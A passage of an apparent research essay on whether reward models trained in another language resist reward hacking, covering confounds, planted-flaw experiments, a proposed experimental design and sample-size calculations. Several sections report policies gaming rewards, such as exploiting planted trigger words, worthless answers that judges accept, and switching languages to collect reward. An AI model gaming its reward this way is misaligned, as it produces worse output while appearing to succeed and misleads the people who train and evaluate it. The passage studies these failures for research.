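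If the judge is in error, a bias towards length is a plausible cause in dialogue, where the reward models made many of the same mistakes as a rule based on length. A judge that also favours long answers would count padding as an improvement. For summaries, the instructions may have contributed. Wu and colleagues adapted them from an English-only study and still defined a coherent summary as one "free of English errors", even when the summaries were in Spanish or Turkish. The human judges had the same instructions but may have found it easier to guess what was meant.

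Agreement between language-model judges is weak evidence that a ranking is correct. In dialogue, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 ranked every pair of reward models in the same order for all three policies, but people disagreed with them about the English and Spanish policies. In best-of-64 summaries, the two judges agreed on whether the foreign reward model beat the native one in 21 of 30 pairings, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

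A shared preference for English-like text could help explain why LLM judges rated the English reward model so highly. Across the four best-of-64 comparisons that people also judged (summaries and dialogue, each in English and Spanish), PaLM-2-L gave the English reward model the highest win rate every time and GPT-4 did so three times. People ranked the Spanish reward model first in all four, ahead of the English one by an average of 2.9 points. However, the interval around that lead runs from about −4 to +9, and under PPO people preferred the English reward model to the Spanish one for both policies. If the LLM judges' preference is real, it would inflate the English reward model's apparent quality in every target language. In the win-rate formula, it would therefore raise that model's quality term ($a_s$) and barely affect the estimated effect of matching languages ($c$).

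The protection view depends on a different kind of shared error, between the judges and the native reward model. If GPT-4 also overrated *además*, for example, a foreign reward model would get no credit for avoiding the word. The agreement figures cannot rule this out, because Wu and colleagues averaged them over native and foreign pairings. Separate figures would help, because a judge that overrated the same features as the native reward model should agree with people less often about responses that model had selected.

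## What a multilingual experiment can establish

Even an unbiased judge could only determine which of two policies wrote better responses. Explaining the result requires knowing what else differed between the reward models. One could make three claims about foreign reward models, and the published experiments support some better than others.

| Claim | What would establish it | Closest published evidence |
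|---|---|---|
| A reward model transfers to another language | An independent judge prefers the aligned policy to the unaligned one | The 30 foreign pairings of Wu and colleagues |
| A foreign reward model can beat a native one | A pairing chosen in advance keeps its lead in new training runs and on new prompts | The repeated policy training of Hong and colleagues |
| It does so because lexical shortcuts are harder to exploit in another language | The native policy gains less because it uses words that its reward model overrates | None |

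There is good evidence that reward models transfer across six languages for summarisation, but transfer seems to depend on the texts. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues trained their policies and reward models only on WikiLingua, a collection of how-to articles. Under best-of-$n$, the reward models for the other five languages gave the English policy win rates of 29% to 39%, compared with 47% to 53% on the full data. If the unaligned policy in this comparison was also trained only on WikiLingua, these reward models made the English summaries worse. The tables give no figure for an English reward model trained this way, so the change of language may not be the cause.

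The second claim needs only one real example, but a lead from a single training run could disappear in the next. Hong and colleagues averaged over five runs, and the English reward model still outperformed the native-language ones in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but those native-language models were trained on machine translations. No published study appears to show an English reward model outperforming, across repeated runs, one trained on native speakers' judgements.

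To support the third claim, an experimenter would have to show that the native reward model overrates certain words, that the policy uses them more as optimisation continues, and that this lowers the quality of its output. The foreign reward model should give those words no comparable bonus, and removing the bonus from the native reward model should remove its disadvantage. The bag-of-words regressions provide only weak evidence for the first of these steps and do not address the others.

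### What else differs between two reward models

For summaries, Wu and colleagues trained their English reward model on 1.6 to 1.8 times as many ratings as the others. By the logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues, that difference alone would let a developer move the policy about 0.5 to 0.6 nats further with the English reward model. For dialogue, the English reward model had more than eight times as many comparisons as the Russian one, which would allow about 2.1 nats more. The rule is approximate, and the Turkish reward model did well with few ratings, but an experimenter can easily avoid the problem by training each reward model on the same number of examples.

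Differences in the source texts are harder to remove. The German, English and Turkish summaries all came partly from WikiLingua, but the German ones also came from MLSum, the English ones from XSum and XL-Sum, and the Turkish ones from XL-Sum. Restricting the experiment to WikiLingua changed the win rates for pairings between English and another language by 3 to 20 points. Less data or different test articles may explain some of that change, but the change is much larger than the usual gap between native and foreign reward models.

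Annotators can also create differences that look like effects of language. For the HelpSteer3-Preference data, Wang and colleagues told the multilingual annotators to penalise responses in an unexpected language. A reward model trained on those ratings might stop a policy from drifting into English, and someone who did not know about the instruction might attribute this to the languages themselves. The multilingual annotators also rated many pairs of responses as nearly tied, whereas the English-language annotators more often had a clear favourite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

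Translating one dataset into every language keeps the raters and texts the same, but adds translation errors, which in Hong and colleagues' study affected every language except English. Wu and colleagues used a better control in their study of translated training data for policies. English policies trained on summaries translated from other languages had an average ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, of 26.4, compared with 38.9 for a policy trained on the original English data. Policies trained on English data that had been translated into each of the other languages and back averaged 36.1. Two rounds of translation errors therefore lowered the score by about 3 points, and most of the 12-point loss came from other differences between the datasets. The same method could show how much translation harms a reward model.

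Uneven pretraining affects both the reward model and the policy. English made up the largest share of mT5's pretraining text, followed by Russian, Spanish, German, Turkish and Vietnamese. The two models can also differ in how well they transfer. In machine translation, *GRRM* (2026) reports that a reward model generalised well to new languages, while the policy lost much of its benefit in those languages. Results from one base model may not hold for another. Dobler and colleagues found that for two of their nine models, Bengali was the best foreign training language for Chinese, and they warn against drawing conclusions from a single model or language.

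Repeating the training matters because reward models and policies both vary between runs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* reports accuracies averaged over three runs, most with a standard error of one percentage point. For legal questions in Korean, the standard error was three points, which implies a standard deviation of about five points between runs. Policy training can vary even more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed.

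KL divergence is also difficult to compare across languages. Suppose training changes a policy by 0.03 nats per token in both Russian and Vietnamese, but a Russian summary has 60 tokens and a Vietnamese one has 120. The total is 1.8 nats in Russian and 3.6 in Vietnamese. An average per token would hide that difference, and it would not be comparable with the best-of-$n$ formula, which applies to whole responses. Different tokenisation can also raise the divergence measured on tokens without changing the text a reader sees. But tokenisation cannot explain the whole difference between languages, since Wu and colleagues' Vietnamese policies moved about 60 times as far as their Russian ones on average. Comparing native and foreign reward models on the same policy avoids most of the problem.

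The same penalty coefficient $\beta$ can have different effects on the ideal policy under different reward models, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Wu and colleagues did not tune the settings for each pairing because of the cost. Best-of-$n$ does not have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Experiments with planted flaws

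Researchers can plant a known flaw in the reward and see whether a policy finds it. Several recent studies have done this, mostly for mathematics and with automatic checkers or language model judges, and their results support part of the protection view. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can produce the text that triggers it.

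*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted trigger words in a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, rewarding wrong answers for containing "python" lowered the share of problems the policy solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy could start an answer with "Certainly" and still reason correctly, but "python" led it to write faulty code. A planted connective such as "moreover" might therefore become very common without much harm, so an experimenter should measure both its frequency and the quality of the responses.

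The closest precedent for predicting which flaw a policy will exploit comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening bracket. They taught a small policy to produce each kind at one of three rates, rotating the rates between training runs so that no kind was always the commonest. For each kind of answer they then calculated

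$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256), $\hat p$ is the share of those responses that are of this kind, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts them. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure, but in only six did that flaw also have the highest false-positive rate. The policy never exploited a flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs.

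If that threshold applied to the earlier example of Spanish summaries, *además* would be well above it and "moreover" well below. A word in a tenth of the summaries has an exposure of 25.6 if the reward model always favours it, while a word in one summary in 10,000 has an exposure of 0.026. However, a one-point bonus for a word is a weaker incentive than full marks for a worthless answer, and the threshold probably depends on the training settings. *SimHack* (2026) found that changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses could greatly change when hacking began, even with the same starting policy.

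Early results can also miss a flaw that matters later. Lyu and colleagues did six runs with only two planted kinds of answer. In four of these, the more common kind had the higher exposure, although the judge accepted the rarer kind more often. The policy exploited the more common kind first in all four, but in three the rarer kind had replaced it by the end. The rarer kind's higher false-positive rate mattered more once most responses already earned a reward. A foreign-language shortcut with a large bonus could emerge late in the same way.

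None of these experiments compared a native reward model with a foreign one. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found studies that carried out separate parts of such a test, but none that planted a word preference in one language and optimised a policy against it in another language.

### A proposed design

A test that combines these parts could start with four languages, English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. In each, native speakers write prompts on the same topics and compare 10,000 pairs of responses under the same instructions. People or software then translate each dataset into the other three languages. This gives 16 training sets of equal size, four originals and 12 translations. The experimenter trains five reward models on each set and uses every reward model with a policy in each of the four languages.

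The cleanest comparison uses only translations. Take the English dataset in its Spanish and Portuguese versions, so that both reward models learn from the same raters and both suffer translation errors. Let $w(s,t)$ be the win rate of a policy in language $t$ with a reward model trained on the version in language $s$. The effect $c$ of matching the languages is then

$$c = \tfrac12\Big\{\big[w(\text{es},\text{es}) - w(\text{pt},\text{es})\big] - \big[w(\text{es},\text{pt}) - w(\text{pt},\text{pt})\big]\Big\}.$$

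If one translation is better than the other, the advantage appears in both square brackets and cancels. Suppose the Spanish policy has a win rate of 58% with the Spanish reward model and 60% with the Portuguese one, while the Portuguese policy has 61% with the Spanish reward model and 59% with the Portuguese one. Then $c = \tfrac12(-2-2) = -2$, so matching the languages lowers the win rate by two percentage points. Repeating the comparison with the other datasets shows whether the result depends on who supplied the ratings. Translating their data into another language and back would give native reward models the same kind of translation errors.

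For best-of-$n$, each policy writes 16,384 responses to every test prompt, and all the reward models score the same responses. This allows optimisation up to about 8.7 nats, compared with 3.2 for 64 samples. The experimenter does not need new samples for every smaller $n$. If a prompt has $N$ responses sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and $g_{(k)}$ is the gold reward of the $k$th, the expected gold reward of the best of $n$ is

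$$G_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_{(k)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the $k$th response is the best of $n$ responses chosen at random. Averaging $G_n$ over prompts gives the whole curve, including any peak. The gold reward should come from a large model with different pretraining and be checked against human judgements at several values of $n$.

The second part of the design plants a word preference. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) provides a precedent for planting such a pattern in preference data. In one of its settings, 90% of correct solutions contained a particular word or number and rejected ones never did. A weaker pattern would be more realistic, and one can choose its strength exactly. Suppose that the experimenter adds "moreover" to responses at random, but more often to preferred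 ones. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which only the preferred response receives the word, and $B$ the share in which only the rejected one does. If the choice does not otherwise depend on quality, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = q_1 - q_2 + \log\frac{A}{B}$$

for a pair in which only $y_1$ contains the word, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the two responses. A reward model that fits the data perfectly will therefore give the word a bonus of $\log(A/B)$. When $A$ is 2.7 times $B$, the bonus is one point.

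Each reward model with a planted pattern needs a control trained on the same data without the pattern. The experimenter can then track how the gap between the two scores widens during optimisation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a gap to date the start of hacking, but only when the shortcut has also become common. A second planted phrase should be one whose overuse is likely to make summaries worse, such as "among other things", which writers often use in place of details.

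Three measurements would trace the planted bonus from the data to the policy. Adding the word and its translation to existing texts would show how much of the bonus carries over. Counting both words in the outputs would show whether the policy exploits the bonus. Comparing the gold reward with the twin's would measure the loss in quality. Scoring Spanish responses after translating them into English, an option considered in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, would further test whether the mismatch had protected the reward.

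The reinforcement learning runs also need a check for mixed languages, because a Spanish policy could insert the English word. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes policies that were supposed to translate into Chinese but exploited the reward by writing text that was not in Chinese. Wang and colleagues found English and Chinese words in reasoning that a language detector had labelled as Thai, so a detector that labels only the whole response would be too coarse.

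Finally, the planted words should differ in how much they overlap between languages. Spanish and Portuguese share *finalmente* ("finally") but not *además* ("moreover"), which is *além disso* in Portuguese. A Portuguese policy could therefore earn a bonus planted on *finalmente* in Spanish ratings, even if the reward model responds only to spelling. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so training a reward model on one script and using it with a policy in the other would change the spelling of every word but not the language. The amount of pretraining text may differ between the scripts, so the experimenter should test both directions.

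### What each view predicts

| Measurement | A mismatch protects | Reward-model quality explains the gain | A mismatch weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of matching languages, $c$, as $n$ grows | becomes more negative | stays near zero | becomes more positive |
| Peak of the gold-reward curve | earlier with the native reward model | the same for reward models of equal quality | earlier with the foreign reward model |
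| A planted word with a different spelling in each language | the native policy exploits it much more | language makes no difference to the harm | the foreign reward model makes other errors that do more harm |
| More shared vocabulary or script | the advantage of a foreign reward model shrinks | no effect once quality is equal | the disadvantage of a foreign reward model shrinks |

The result may well be mixed, with the native policy exploiting the planted word while $c$ stays near zero in the ordinary data. That would mean the proposed mechanism works, but natural word preferences are too weak or too rare to matter at the distances tested. If the bonus for "moreover" carries over almost fully to *además*, the protection view fails for that word, whatever the win rates are. The planted test is therefore more informative about the mechanism, while the ordinary data show whether it matters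 in practice.

### How many comparisons it takes

Small differences require many judgements. For two independent groups with win rates near $p$, the number of comparisons needed in each group is about

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $p = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.02$, $m$ is about 9,400.

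| Comparisons per reward model | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 19 points |
| 250 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 2,500 | 4 points |
| 9,400 | 2 points |

The first two rows match the size of Wu and colleagues' human evaluations. Those evaluations were large enough to show that alignment helped in many pairings, but they could easily miss a difference of several points between two reward models.

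Using the same prompts for both reward models reduces the number of prompts needed, because the unaligned response is easier to beat on some prompts than on others. The number becomes $m \approx 7.85\,\psi/\delta^2$, where $\psi$ is the share of prompts on which only one of the two reward models' responses beats the unaligned response. If the two models' results were independent, they would differ on 48% of prompts. If they differ on only 24%, about 4,700 prompts are enough, each with two judgements.

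The experiment needs fewer judgements if judges compare the two aligned policies' responses directly, rather than comparing each with the unaligned policy's response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 61% and 59% against the same unaligned policy imply that the better policy wins 52.1% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 4,500 judgements in total, compared with 18,800 for two independent groups. In best-of-$n$, two reward models will sometimes choose the same response, and those prompts need no judgement. If a judge's errors halve the measured difference, the experiment needs four times as many comparisons.

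More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose that repeated runs have win rates with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the scatter in Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 summaries. Even with unlimited prompts, detecting a two-point difference between one native and one foreign reward model would take about six runs of each. Crossing every source language with every target language is more efficient, because all the pairings contribute to the estimate of $c$. With four languages, five runs per pairing and the same scatter, its standard error would be

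$$1.2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{60}} \approx 0.31 \text{ points},$$

which is small enough to detect an effect of about 0.9 points. This assumes that the scatter comes from the training runs. If particular language pairs work unusually well or badly together, repeating the runs will not average that out, and the experiment will need more languages.
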